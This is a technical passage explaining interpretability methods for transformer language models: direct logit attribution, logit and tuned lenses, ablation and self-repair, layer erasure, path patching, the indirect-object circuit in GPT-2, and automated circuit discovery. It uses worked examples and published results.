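The unembedding gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Direct logit attribution splits one token's score among the layers by applying the unembedding to each write separately. If $u_y$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token $y$, the score is

$$z_y = \sum_{k=0}^{L} \frac{u_y \cdot (\gamma \odot w^{(k)})}{s}$$

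Here $w^{(0)}$ is the embedding, $\gamma$ is the learned scale of the final normalisation, and $s$ is the number by which that normalisation divided the state in this run. Each term is one layer's share of the score, and with $s$ held fixed, the shares add up to it exactly. The same calculation works for single heads and neurons, since each adds its own vector to the state.

A layer's share of one token's score means little unless it is compared with the layer's share of other tokens' scores. If a layer adds 3 to every token's score, its share of the answer's score is 3, but the probabilities don't change. Researchers therefore subtract the average score over the vocabulary, as McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues do in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), or divide the difference between two tokens' scores among the layers, as Janiak, Rager and colleagues do in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*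 (2023).

Layers with equal shares of a token's score can change its probability by different amounts. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, which start with equal scores, and two layers each add 2 to the answer's score. The first layer raises the answer's probability by 38 percentage points, from 50% to 88%, and the second raises it by 10, from 88% to 98%. If the layers made their additions in the opposite order, each would have the other's increase.

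### Reading the prediction partway up

The logit lens unembeds the state after each layer, so it measures the level reached by that point rather than the layer's share of the output. If the answer's probability is 10% after layer 20, 60% after layer 21 and 90% after layer 22, the sum of these levels, 160%, is meaningless, but the increases of 50 and 30 points add up to the total rise between layers 20 and 22.

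Such an increase differs from the layer's direct logit attribution, even before softmax, because the lens divides by the size of the current state, whereas direct logit attribution divides by the size of the final one. When a state goes from $(3, 0)$ to $(3, 4)$, its first coordinate after normalisation falls from 1.41 to 0.85. If the answer's score depends only on that coordinate, the lens shows a drop, but the layer's direct logit attribution is zero because the layer added nothing to that coordinate.

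The logit lens also assumes that middle layers represent candidate tokens in the same directions as the last layer does. Lad and colleagues saw little movement towards the final prediction in the first half of a model, but part of the prediction may already have been present in a form that the unembedding could not read. The tuned lens, from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, addresses this by transforming each layer's state before unembedding it. Each layer has its own linear map and constant, trained to bring the resulting prediction as close as possible to the model's final one.

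This gives a better reading of intermediate states, but each reading still reflects everything accumulated up to that layer, so the readings don't sum to the output. A trained translator may also rely on information that predicts the final answer but that the model's later layers never use.

### Exact shares of a probability

Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, splits the probability itself. Let $f(h)$ be the probability that the logit lens gives the chosen token at state $h$. IG-Lens draws a straight line from each state to the next and adds up the slopes of $f$ along it, as integrated gradients do:

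$$\int_0^1 \nabla f\big(h^{(l-1)} + a\,w^{(l)}\big) \cdot w^{(l)}\, da \;=\; f\big(h^{(l)}\big) - f\big(h^{(l-1)}\big)$$

The equality follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. When we add the shares of all the layers, each intermediate value of $f$ is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is exactly the final probability minus the probability at a chosen baseline. Nguyen uses an average vector over the sequence as the baseline.

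The right-hand side is the difference between two successive logit-lens readings, so the integral isn't needed to compute it. Nguyen's default calculation divides each line into steps and adds up the changes in $f$. The intermediate values cancel, leaving only the difference between the endpoints, which is why 4 steps and 64 steps gave the same shares on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Subtracting successive logit-lens readings therefore gives an additive decomposition, although Nguyen writes that the logit lens offers none.

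The shares can still be informative. Nguyen followed this model as it answered "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi." For the word "capital", the state after layer 12 already accounted for 0.959 of the probability, and layer 14's share was −0.081. The tokeniser splits "Hanoi" in two, and for the second part, "anoi", the last layer supplied 0.59. These values depend on which layers we include. Layer 12 was the lowest in the table, so its share covers everything from the baseline up to layer 12.

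An exact sum is not evidence of what each layer caused. If we assigned every intermediate state an arbitrary number between 0 and 1 and kept the two ends fixed, the differences between successive states would still add up to the total change. Suppose layer 5 writes that the text is about Vietnam, in a direction that the unembedding ignores, and layer 15 reads this and writes "Hanoi". IG-Lens gives layer 15 almost all the credit and layer 5 almost none, even though the model would not produce "Hanoi" without layer 5.

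Nguyen acknowledges that IG-Lens ignores whatever a layer contributes through later blocks, and recommends direct logit attribution for measuring a layer's total effect. This is mistaken because direct logit attribution ignores those contributions too.

Nguyen also proposes a causal test but reports no results from it. If a prediction first becomes readable at some layer, removing that layer should lower the predicted token's probability more than removing other layers. The test could fail even if the layer supplied the prediction, because later layers may compensate for its removal.

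### Direct and total effects

McGrath and colleagues show why direct logit attribution measures the direct effect. Replace one layer's write $w$ with another vector $\tilde w$, and hold all the other writes and the normalisation at their original values. Only one term of the sum changes, so the score changes by

$$\frac{u_y \cdot \big(\gamma \odot (\tilde w - w)\big)}{s}$$

If $\tilde w$ is zero, the score falls by exactly the layer's share. The total effect also includes the responses of later layers.

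The two effects can differ greatly. In each case below, A is a layer and B is a later layer that may depend on it. The numbers are contributions to the answer's score.

| Case | A adds | B adds normally | B adds without A | A's direct effect | A's total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is a backup for A | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| B erases what A wrote | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B turns A's write into the answer | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

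In the backup case, the score is 2.5 with both layers and 2 without A, so removing A lowers it by only 0.5. In the erasure case, the score is 0 with or without A. In the last case, A gets no share of the score, although the whole score depends on it.

Direct effects add up to the score if the normalisation is frozen, but total effects may not. In the backup case, removing either A or B alone lowers the score by 0.5, while removing both lowers it by 2.5.

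Layer A can still affect the output even if B later erases its write. If a third layer reads A's write before B removes it, and adds 3 to the score as a result, A's total effect is 3, even though the direct effects of A and B still cancel.

### Later layers that make up for a loss

McGrath and colleagues found both backup and erasure in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's direct effect on the score of the model's top token. To find the total effect, they replaced the layer's write at the last position with its writes on 15 other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct one. They had expected it to be at least as large, since removing a write can also disrupt the layers that rely on it.

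In the examples that McGrath and colleagues examined closely, one later attention layer raised the answer's score more than usual, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect. The late MLPs, which normally lower the top token's score, also lowered it less once the attention write was gone.

Around the middle of the model, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the lost direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the response. Almost all of that response came from the MLPs, so the apparent repair at this depth was mostly the MLPs erasing less.

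Some researchers had suspected that such backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found backups in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. They suggest that training might occasionally damage components and so reward redundancy, but they did not test this.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same behaviour with smaller interventions and ordinary text. They replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output on unrelated text. They did this on a million tokens for Pythia-1B and ran similar tests on other model families. They defined self-repair as the direct effect the head loses minus the drop in the correct token's score. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the self-repair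 is 0.3.

This difference does not distinguish a backup from erasure. In the erasure case above, removing A takes away a direct effect of 2 and the score does not change, so the measured self-repair is 2, although no layer has taken over A's role. To tell the cases apart, we have to check what the later layer was doing before we removed A.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied widely between tokens. On some tokens the self-repair exceeded the head's own direct effect, so removing a head that seemed to help the correct answer raised that answer's score. Rushing and Nanda traced the erasure by MLPs to small groups of neurons, which differed from prompt to prompt.

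They attribute a substantial part of self-repair, possibly 30%, to the final normalisation, which scales up the remaining contributions when a removal shortens the state. If $s$ is the original size, $s'$ the new one and $\Delta$ the change in the head's direct effect, and no later block responds, then the score changes by

$$\left(\frac{s}{s'} - 1\right) z_y + \frac{s}{s'}\,\Delta$$

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on a score of 10, and removing it makes $s/s'$ equal to 1.02, the score changes by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$. By the definition above, the self-repair is 0.19, even though no other component's output changed.

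This effect is common enough to matter. Rushing and Nanda studied an attention head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Replacing the head's output with its output from other text shrank the state on 91% of these tokens, and replacing it with zeros shrank the state on all of them.

### Later layers that remove earlier writes

Janiak and colleagues studied erasure in GELU-4L, a four-layer transformer. To measure how much of a write $b$ is present in another vector $a$, they use the projection ratio

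$$\mathrm{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

The ratio is 1 if $a$ contains $b$ in full, 0 if it contains none of it, and −1 if it contains the exact opposite. In a test on 300 samples of training text, $b$ was the write of one first-layer attention head and $a$ was the residual stream at each later point. The ratio stayed close to 1 through the second layer, then fell almost to 0 after attention in the third. Six of the third layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to the first head, and together they typically removed 90.7% of its write.

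Janiak and colleagues tested whether these six heads were responding to the write by subtracting it from the input the heads use to compute their values. The ratio after the third layer's attention was then 0.91, compared with 0.12 in the normal run. This is good evidence that the heads read the write and cancel it.

The erasure also shows up in direct logit attribution. When the first-layer head seemed to favour one of the model's top two tokens, the part of the six heads' output that depended on that head tended to favour the other ($r = -0.70$). On average, this part offset about 61% of the first-layer head's apparent contribution.

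Janiak and colleagues then built four prompts on which direct logit attribution gives the first-layer head a misleadingly large share. One ends "either on the top or on the", and the model correctly predicts "bottom". The head seems to favour "bottom" over "top", but its share stayed about the same when they replaced its input with unrelated text, so it was not using the prompt to choose the answer. For other heads with large shares, the same replacement changed the result greatly.

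This prompt test shows a problem with direct logit attribution that is separate from erasure. The method compares a head's write with zero, so a head that writes almost the same vector on every text can receive a large share of the output each time. If we instead compare the write with the same head's writes on other texts, its direct effect nearly disappears.

Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model, but more recent evidence suggests that a weaker form of erasure is widespread. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the writes of every pair of layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, adjacent layers tended to write in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. They did not find this in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models.

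If two adjacent writes have equal length, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second removes a fifth of the first, far less than the 90.7% in GELU-4L. The pattern was strongest in the first two thirds of each model. Writes from layers further apart were mostly unrelated or pointed in similar directions, which fits the finding of Aubry and colleagues that successive writes share some overall direction.

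Patrawala and colleagues found no such pattern in OLMo 7B after 5% of its training. The pattern had begun to appear by 21% and strengthened after that, so training produces it. In Llama 3.1 8B, a newline token had an average of 12.4 pairs of adjacent layers with a cosine below −0.1, while the word "sustainability" had 7.6.

Patrawala and colleagues also changed how much of a layer's write reached the next layer. Doubling the write made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing it often made the next layer write in the same direction as the missing one, most strongly in the early layers. The same layer can therefore partly reverse the previous layer's write or, if that write is missing, partly replace it. They caution that removing a write completely gives the model inputs it never normally receives, and that the replacement may have a separate cause from the reversal.

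The reversal is selective. Patrawala and colleagues approximated the next layer's response to small changes and looked at the fifty directions that contributed most to the earlier write, which together accounted for at least 15% of its variance. The next layer almost completely cancelled some directions and strengthened others by about half. The researchers propose that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer removes the ones that don't suit the context, but they did not test this directly.

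The calculation tracks only what happens along each original direction. A layer could cancel a feature in one direction and write the same information in another, which would move the information rather than remove it. The experiments also do not measure the effect on the answer's score, so we cannot use them to determine how much adjacent layers' shares cancel in direct logit attribution.

### When rankings of layers disagree

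People who shrink or fine-tune models also rank layers by importance, often with measures that aren't based on shares of an output. Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) compared several of these measures in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* State-space models, such as Mamba, carry information along the text in a fixed-size memory instead of using attention. Like transformers, they add each layer's output to a running sum.

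For the first measure, ablation, Abbes and colleagues skipped one layer at a time and recorded how much the model's loss rose. For the second, update size, they fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights while leaving the original weights fixed, and measured the size of each layer's addition. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two measures and averaged it over ten tasks.

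| Model | Type | Correlation between ablation and update size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Transformer | −0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Transformer | −0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B | Transformer | −0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | Transformer | −0.06 |
| Qwen3-32B | Transformer | +0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Transformer | +0.01 |
| Mamba-2.8B | State-space | +0.28 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | State-space | −0.02 |

The average was −0.39 for the eight transformers with up to 14 billion parameters and +0.24 for the four original Mamba models. In smaller transformers, fine-tuning therefore tends to change the most important layers least. This pattern fades in larger transformers. The value for the largest state-space model is also close to zero, so the contrast between the two families may hold only for small models.

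Abbes and colleagues repeated the measurement on 13 models while fine-tuning all the weights, and the correlation had the same sign in every case, so LoRA did not cause the disagreement.

A third measure uses the size of a layer's gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's weights, before fine-tuning. In transformers, its ranking of layers agreed with ablation (+0.47) and disagreed with update size (−0.66). But gradient sizes were nearly equal across layers, so their ranking may depend on small differences. In Mamba, all the measures tended to agree.

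Abbes and colleagues explain the transformer result partly through the residual stream. For a small write, the effect of removing layer $l$ on the loss is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h^{(L)}} \cdot (I + J_L)\cdots(I + J_{l+1})\, w^{(l)}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $J_k$ describes how layer $k$'s write responds to small changes in its input. Multiplying out the identity matrices gives the direct effect, and the remaining terms are the effects through later layers. An early write has more later layers to pass through, and those layers depend on what the early ones have built. Fine-tuning, on the other hand, can change the output directly by altering late layers, without disturbing much else. In Qwen3-8B, ablation picks out mainly the first layer, while the largest updates are near the end.

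The first layer accounts for much, but not all, of this contrast. On average, it made up 62% of the total ablation effect in transformers and 19% in Mamba. When Abbes and colleagues excluded it, the average correlation for transformers up to 14 billion parameters changed only from −0.39 to −0.35.

The residual stream cannot explain why Mamba differs, because Mamba has one too. Abbes and colleagues argue that each Mamba layer reads the current token through a learned gate, which spreads importance more evenly. In the standard Mamba design, however, this gate takes its input from the residual stream, much as attention does. They also cite how Mamba's recurrence weakens signals with distance, but the recurrence runs along the text, not from layer to layer. They call their account partial.

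Zamba2-2.7B, which combines both kinds of block, provides better evidence that the type of block matters. Its nine attention blocks are 17% of the layers. They received 36% of the LoRA updates but accounted for only 10% of the total ablation effect. Comparing blocks within one model avoids differences in training data and model size, but the evidence covers only that model.

The choice of measure has practical consequences. Abbes and colleagues fine-tuned models on one task and then on another, changing only a few layers. In transformers, changing the layers with the largest updates multiplied perplexity on the first task by 3.24 on average, compared with 2.33 for those with the smallest. Much of this gap comes from the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, where the factors were 6.83 and 2.67. In state-space models, the choice of layers made no reliable difference.

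### Choosing a measure

| Question | Measure | Do the layers' values add up? |
|---|---|---|
| Which writes raise or lower the answer's score in this run? | Direct logit attribution | Yes, to the score |
| How well can the answer be read after a given layer? | Logit lens or tuned lens | No |
| How much does the readable probability change at each layer? | IG-Lens | Yes, to the change from the baseline |
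| What happens to the output without this layer? | Ablation | No |
| How sensitive is the loss to small changes in a layer's weights? | Gradient size | No |
| Which layers does fine-tuning change most? | Update size | No |

For a particular answer, a researcher should measure a layer's direct and total effects, and record how each later layer's direct effect changes when that layer is removed. A later layer that starts to raise the answer's score is acting as a backup, while one that stops lowering it had been erasing earlier layers' contributions. The researcher should also repeat the measurement with the final normalisation frozen, to see how much of the apparent repair comes from rescaling.

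The result also depends on what replaces the removed write. Replacing it with zeros measures what the whole write contributes, while replacing it with the layer's output on other texts measures what is specific to this prompt. Either replacement changes the input of every later layer at once, so researchers have to separate the routes through those layers to learn which ones used the write, and for what.

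## Tracing separate routes between components and features

Path patching tests whether a particular later component used an earlier component's write by changing that write only in the later component's input and measuring the effect on the model's output. Csordás and colleagues made the same kind of change when they subtracted one layer's write from a single later layer's input, but they measured only how the later layer's write changed.

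### Path patching

The method compares an original prompt, on which the model shows some behaviour, with an altered prompt that lacks whatever the behaviour depends on. To test the edge from a sender to a receiver:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save every component's write.
2. Take the receiver's input $h$ on the original prompt and exchange the sender's write for the one from the altered prompt:

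$$\tilde h = h - w_{\text{sender}}(\text{original}) + w_{\text{sender}}(\text{altered})$$

3. Run the original prompt again, but give the receiver $\tilde h$ and let everything after it respond.
4. Measure how much the output has changed.

Suppose component A writes 2 to the residual stream on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one. Component B then writes half of what is in the stream, and C, which comes after B, writes a copy of what is in the stream. If the stream contains nothing else, then on the original prompt A writes 2, B writes 1 and C writes 3, so the final sum is 6. If we change A's write to 0 only in C's input, C receives 1 and writes 1, so the sum falls to 4. If we change it only in B's input, B writes 0 and C writes 2, so the sum is again 4. Changing it only in the final sum also gives 4. Each of A's three edges therefore contributes 2, and together they account for the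 whole drop from 6 to 0 when A's write changes everywhere. The contributions add up exactly because the example, unlike a real model, is linear.

The score for the edge from A to B includes what B passes on to C. To separate those effects, researchers patch longer routes. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) patches two routes together from layer 10's attention to the output, one through MLP 10 and the other through MLP 10 and then MLP 11. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) describes the general method, which gives every path its own copy of the input and lets the researcher choose which copies come from the altered prompt. The number of paths doubles with every block, so making a copy for each one soon becomes impractical. *Observable Propagation* (2023) describes an implementation for single paths that avoids this copying.

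### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the name that appears only once. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher score than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference across all sentences was 3.56 in the right name's favor. The altered prompts used for patching kept the same wording but had three unrelated names, so no name was repeated.

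Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first patched the edge from each head to the output and found that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 favour the right name. (Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting both from 0.) These Name Mover Heads attend to a name and copy it. Patching the edges into their queries then revealed four S-Inhibition Heads, which turn the Name Mover Heads' attention away from the repeated name. Further rounds of patching led to heads that detect the repetition.

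| Sending heads | What receives the change | Layers apart |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token Heads 0.1 and 3.0 | Values of S-Inhibition Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 | 4 to 8 |
| Induction Heads 5.5 and 6.9 | Values of the same S-Inhibition Heads | 1 to 3 |
| Previous Token Heads 2.2 and 4.11 | Keys of the Induction Heads in layers 5 and 6 | 1 to 4 |
| S-Inhibition Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 | Queries of Name Mover Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 | 1 to 3 |

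The longest edges run from layer 0 to layers 7 and 8. They mainly carry the position of the repeated name's first mention, and Wang and colleagues found that this position affected the answer more than the name itself did.

These long edges may be indirect. Wang and colleagues held the other heads at their original outputs but let the MLPs between sender and receiver respond, so a change in head 0.1's write could reach layer 8 through several MLPs. The MLPs matter for the task. Knocking out any single one after the first layer did little harm, but knocking out all of them reduced the average score difference from 3.56 to −1.1.

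Wang and colleagues also patched receivers in groups. They found that head 0.1 affects the values of the four S-Inhibition Heads, so they could not tell whether it affects head 8.10 in particular. Testing one receiver at a time with the MLPs held fixed would show which long edges are direct readings.

The complete circuit has 26 heads. With every other head fixed at its average output, the model kept 87% of the original score difference. This tests the choice of heads more than the connections between them, because the 26 heads could still influence one another through any connection in the model. The circuit also shows self-repair, since it includes eight Backup Name Mover Heads that take over when the main ones are missing.

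A harder test is to remove the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit is complete, performance should fall by about the same amount in both. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads for which this was not true, and found one that left the two score differences 3.09 apart, almost as large as the original score difference of 3.56. The model therefore has ways of doing the task, or of compensating for damage, that the circuit does not include.

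The circuit did help predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by ruling out repeated names, a sentence that repeats both names should cause more errors. The model normally gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 0.7% of the time. This rose to 23.4% with an extra sentence about Mary, but was only 0.4% with an extra sentence about John. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of such examples without knowing the circuit.

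### Searching all the edges

Testing edges by hand is slow, and if every component can read every earlier one, the number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of components. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLPs. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) treat each head's queries, keys and values as separate receivers and count 32,923 edges, including 432 that only connect a head to its own queries, keys and values. By the same count, a model with twice as many layers of the same size would have about 135,000 edges, roughly four times as many.

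Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts at the output and works towards the input. At each component it tries cutting every incoming edge in turn, by giving the receiver the sender's write from the altered prompt. If $G$ is the full model, $H$ what remains of the graph so far and $e$ the edge, the cut becomes permanent if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

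where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of predictions and $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher chooses.

In one task, GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. For this task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. On the indirect-object task, one run kept nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified.

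That run missed the two Negative Name Mover Heads, 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the correct name's score. ACDC found them only when Conmy and colleagues reduced the threshold from 0.0575 to about 0.004, and it also kept heads outside the manual circuit. Some of these extra heads may take part in the task, since Conmy and colleagues do not treat the manual circuits as fully reliable.

The results also depend on how behaviour is measured and on what replaces a write. Conmy and colleagues scored each setting by how well it separated the manual circuit's edges from the rest, with 1 for perfect separation and about 0.5 for guessing. On the indirect-object task, ACDC scored 0.869 when it used Kullback–Leibler divergence and 0.589 when it used the difference between the model's scores for the two names. On a tiny transformer built to reverse a list, whose true circuit is known, ACDC scored 0.200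 when writes were replaced with those from altered inputs and 1.000 when they were replaced with zeros.

Redundancy creates a further problem because ACDC tests edges one at a time. Suppose two heads do the same job and either is enough. ACDC can cut the first head it tests but must then keep the other, so the order of testing determines which head appears in the finished circuit. Conmy and colleagues found that the order affected the result in one of their experiments.

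### Estimating edges from gradients

ACDC needs at least one run of the model for every edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects together. If $M$ is the measure of behaviour and $h_v$ the input to receiver $v$, the score of the edge from sender $u$ is

$$\big(w_u(\text{altered}) - w_u(\text{original})\big) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial h_v}$$

The difference in brackets depends only on the sender, and the slope depends only on the receiver, so once a program has saved both, it can score each edge with one dot product. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the whole procedure takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The researcher then ranks the edges by the size of their scores and keeps the top ones.

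The estimate assumes that the output changes at a constant rate as the write changes. Suppose a component copies its input up to a limit of 1, and the sender supplies 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one. Patching the edge lowers the component's write from 1 to 0, but the slope at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes this failure as the reason for EAP-IG, a version that uses integrated gradients to average the slope over several points between the altered and original inputs. In this example, the slope is 1 for the first third of the way from 0 to 3 and 0 after that, so the average is one third. Multiplying it by the change of 3 gives the correct effect of 1.

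Some measures of behaviour make every slope zero. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) points out that this happens with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that works best for ACDC. The divergence between the model's predictions and themselves is zero, its lowest possible value, and all slopes are zero at a minimum. The paper uses measures specific to each task instead.

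EAP-IG changes all the inputs together, so it doesn't always match the results of patching one edge at a time better than EAP does. Suppose a component multiplies two inputs, both of which are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one. Patching either edge alone lowers the result from 1 to 0. EAP gives each edge the correct effect of 1, but EAP-IG gives each one half.

Ferrando and Voita's *Information Flow Routes* (2024) avoids both gradients and altered prompts. It starts at the prediction and works back. Wherever the model adds vectors $x_i$ to make a sum $y$, the method scores each one by how close it lies to the sum,

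$$\max\big(0,\; \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - x_i \rVert_1\big)$$

and follows only those with a large enough share of the total. This needs a single run on a single prompt. But if a sum of 2 consists of 3 and −1, the 3 scores 1 and the −1 scores 0. Such a method will tend to overlook components that erase earlier writes. It also scores what goes into a receiver's input, whether or not the receiver makes any use of it.

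All these searches return a list of nodes or edges but not the function of each one, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes. Wang and colleagues had to work out the function of each group of heads separately.

### Do different tasks have different circuits?

A circuit describes how a model does a task only if roughly the same circuit appears on different examples of that task. It should also differ from the circuits for unrelated tasks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested both properties on five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They used six tasks, including addition, indirect objects and school science questions.

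For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the 10% of components with the highest scores. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared for at least half of the prompts. They then set the circuit's outputs to zero and measured how much accuracy the model lost. They repeated the analysis with single MLP neurons in place of whole heads and MLPs. With EAP-IG, the results were:

| | Heads and MLPs | Single neurons |
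|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit and not another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of attention heads and MLPs contain mostly the same components on every prompt, but removing another task's circuit harms performance on a task almost as much as removing its own. Removing a neuron circuit harms its own task most, but few of the circuit's neurons recur from one prompt to the next. The results were similar with RelP, which replaces the gradient with a signal from layer-wise relevance propagation.

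The overlap comes mostly from MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. Addition was an exception. When only the components that distinguish its circuit were removed, the models lost 95% of their accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

These tests remove nodes, and removing an MLP cuts every route through it. Two tasks could route different information into or out of the same MLP, and their circuits would still look identical in these tests. Li and Subramani's results weaken claims that a particular set of heads and MLPs is specific to one task, but they don't show whether the edges between those components differ from task to task. Testing that would require cutting edges while leaving the nodes in place.

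The choice of scoring method also changed the circuit, and by more than the choice of task did. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of components they share by the number that appear in either. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, while two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

### The route along the skip connections

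Guo, Du and Chen measured how much of the effect of an early layer's output depends on late layers in *Beyond Importance* (June 2026). They ran GPT-2 small on factual prompts such as "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" and replaced the layer 0 MLP's output at the last position with its output from another prompt. In this example, the correct answer fell from first to 95th place.

The replaced write has a direct effect, as a term of the final sum, and an indirect one through later layers. To separate these effects, Guo and colleagues repeated the run while holding the writes of the late attention and MLP blocks at their original values. Let $Y$ be the correct answer's score minus that of a wrong answer. They calculated

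$$1 - \frac{\text{mean of } (Y_{\text{original}} - Y_{\text{held}})^2}{\text{mean of } (Y_{\text{original}} - Y_{\text{replaced}})^2}$$

which is 0 if holding the late blocks makes no difference and 1 if it restores the original scores completely. Over 500 pairs of prompts, the value was 0.82. Late MLPs alone accounted for 0.57 and late attention alone for 0.17, while the remaining 0.08 was shared between them.

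Guo and colleagues conclude that the early write does not simply travel along the skip connections to the output. Their result supports this, but squaring makes the remaining effect look small. Holding the late blocks fixed left 0.18 of the squared effect, which corresponds to a typical change in $Y$ about 42% as large as before. Some of this remainder may come from early and middle blocks, which could still respond to the replaced write and pass their own changes to the output.

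The experiment also doesn't show how the change reached the late MLPs. They could have read the layer 0 write directly as a term of the residual sum, or responded to middle layers that had read it first. A value of 0.82 is consistent with both the dense graph and the near-chain. To distinguish the two, we would need to patch the edges from the layer 0 MLP to the late MLPs while holding the middle layers' outputs fixed.

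### Features that persist from layer to layer

A head or MLP can do several jobs at once, so many researchers use features as the nodes of their graphs. They often train a separate sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after each layer. Li and Subramani found that circuits made of such features in Gemma-2-2B were about as specific to their tasks as circuits made of neurons, and only slightly more consistent from prompt to prompt.

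Using a separate dictionary for each layer can produce duplicate copies of a feature that persists across layers. Suppose layer 3 writes a feature indicating that the text is in French, no later layer changes it, and layer 30 reads it. The feature is present in the state after every layer from 3 to 29, so each of those 27 dictionaries may learn its own copy. A graph that links only neighbouring layers then shows 26 edges from one copy to the next, followed by one edge to whatever layer 30 writes. In the model, a single edge connects layer 3 to layer 30. The 26 edges between copies only show the skip connection carrying the feature forward, but they look as if each layer had received the feature and passed it on.

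Transcoders avoid most of these copies because they describe what an MLP writes rather than the whole state. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has an encoder vector $e$, which determines how strongly an input activates it, and a decoder vector $d$, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. In the French example, only the transcoder for layer 3 has to include the feature, because the layers in between never write it.

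Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, define the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ as the source's activation multiplied by the slope of the target's activation with respect to it. They take this formula from *Circuit Tracing* by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025). If we freeze normalisation, hold the other features fixed and consider a single token position, the slope for an active target is just a dot product:

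$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

Here $e_t$ includes the frozen scale of the normalisation. If the source has an activation of 2 and writes along $(1, 0)$, and the target reads along $(0.6, 0.8)$, the edge has a value of 1.2. The dot product depends only on the weights, like the coefficients in the communication map of GPT-2 small. The activation $a_s$ multiplies this by how much the source wrote on this prompt. The formula does not depend on how many layers lie between the two features.

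When attention carries the feature from position $j$ to position $p$, the edge also includes the head's attention weight and its value and output matrices:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \,\alpha_{pj}\,\big(e_t \cdot W_{OV}\, d_s\big)$$

The formula treats $\alpha_{pj}$ as a constant, so it shows what a head moved but not why it attended where it did. For an induction head, the formula leaves out the keys that allow the head to find the right earlier token.

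Ding and colleagues used transcoders to study how image models recognise abstract concepts such as "angry". Their graphs lead from colours and shapes through features for concrete things, such as fire, to the abstract concept. They intervened on the intermediate features and found that they affect the result. However, they trace back only positive edges. If one feature contributes 3 to a target and another contributes −2.9, their graph shows the first as a strong cause of a target that is barely active, and omits the second, which almost cancelled the first.

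### Features that write to many layers

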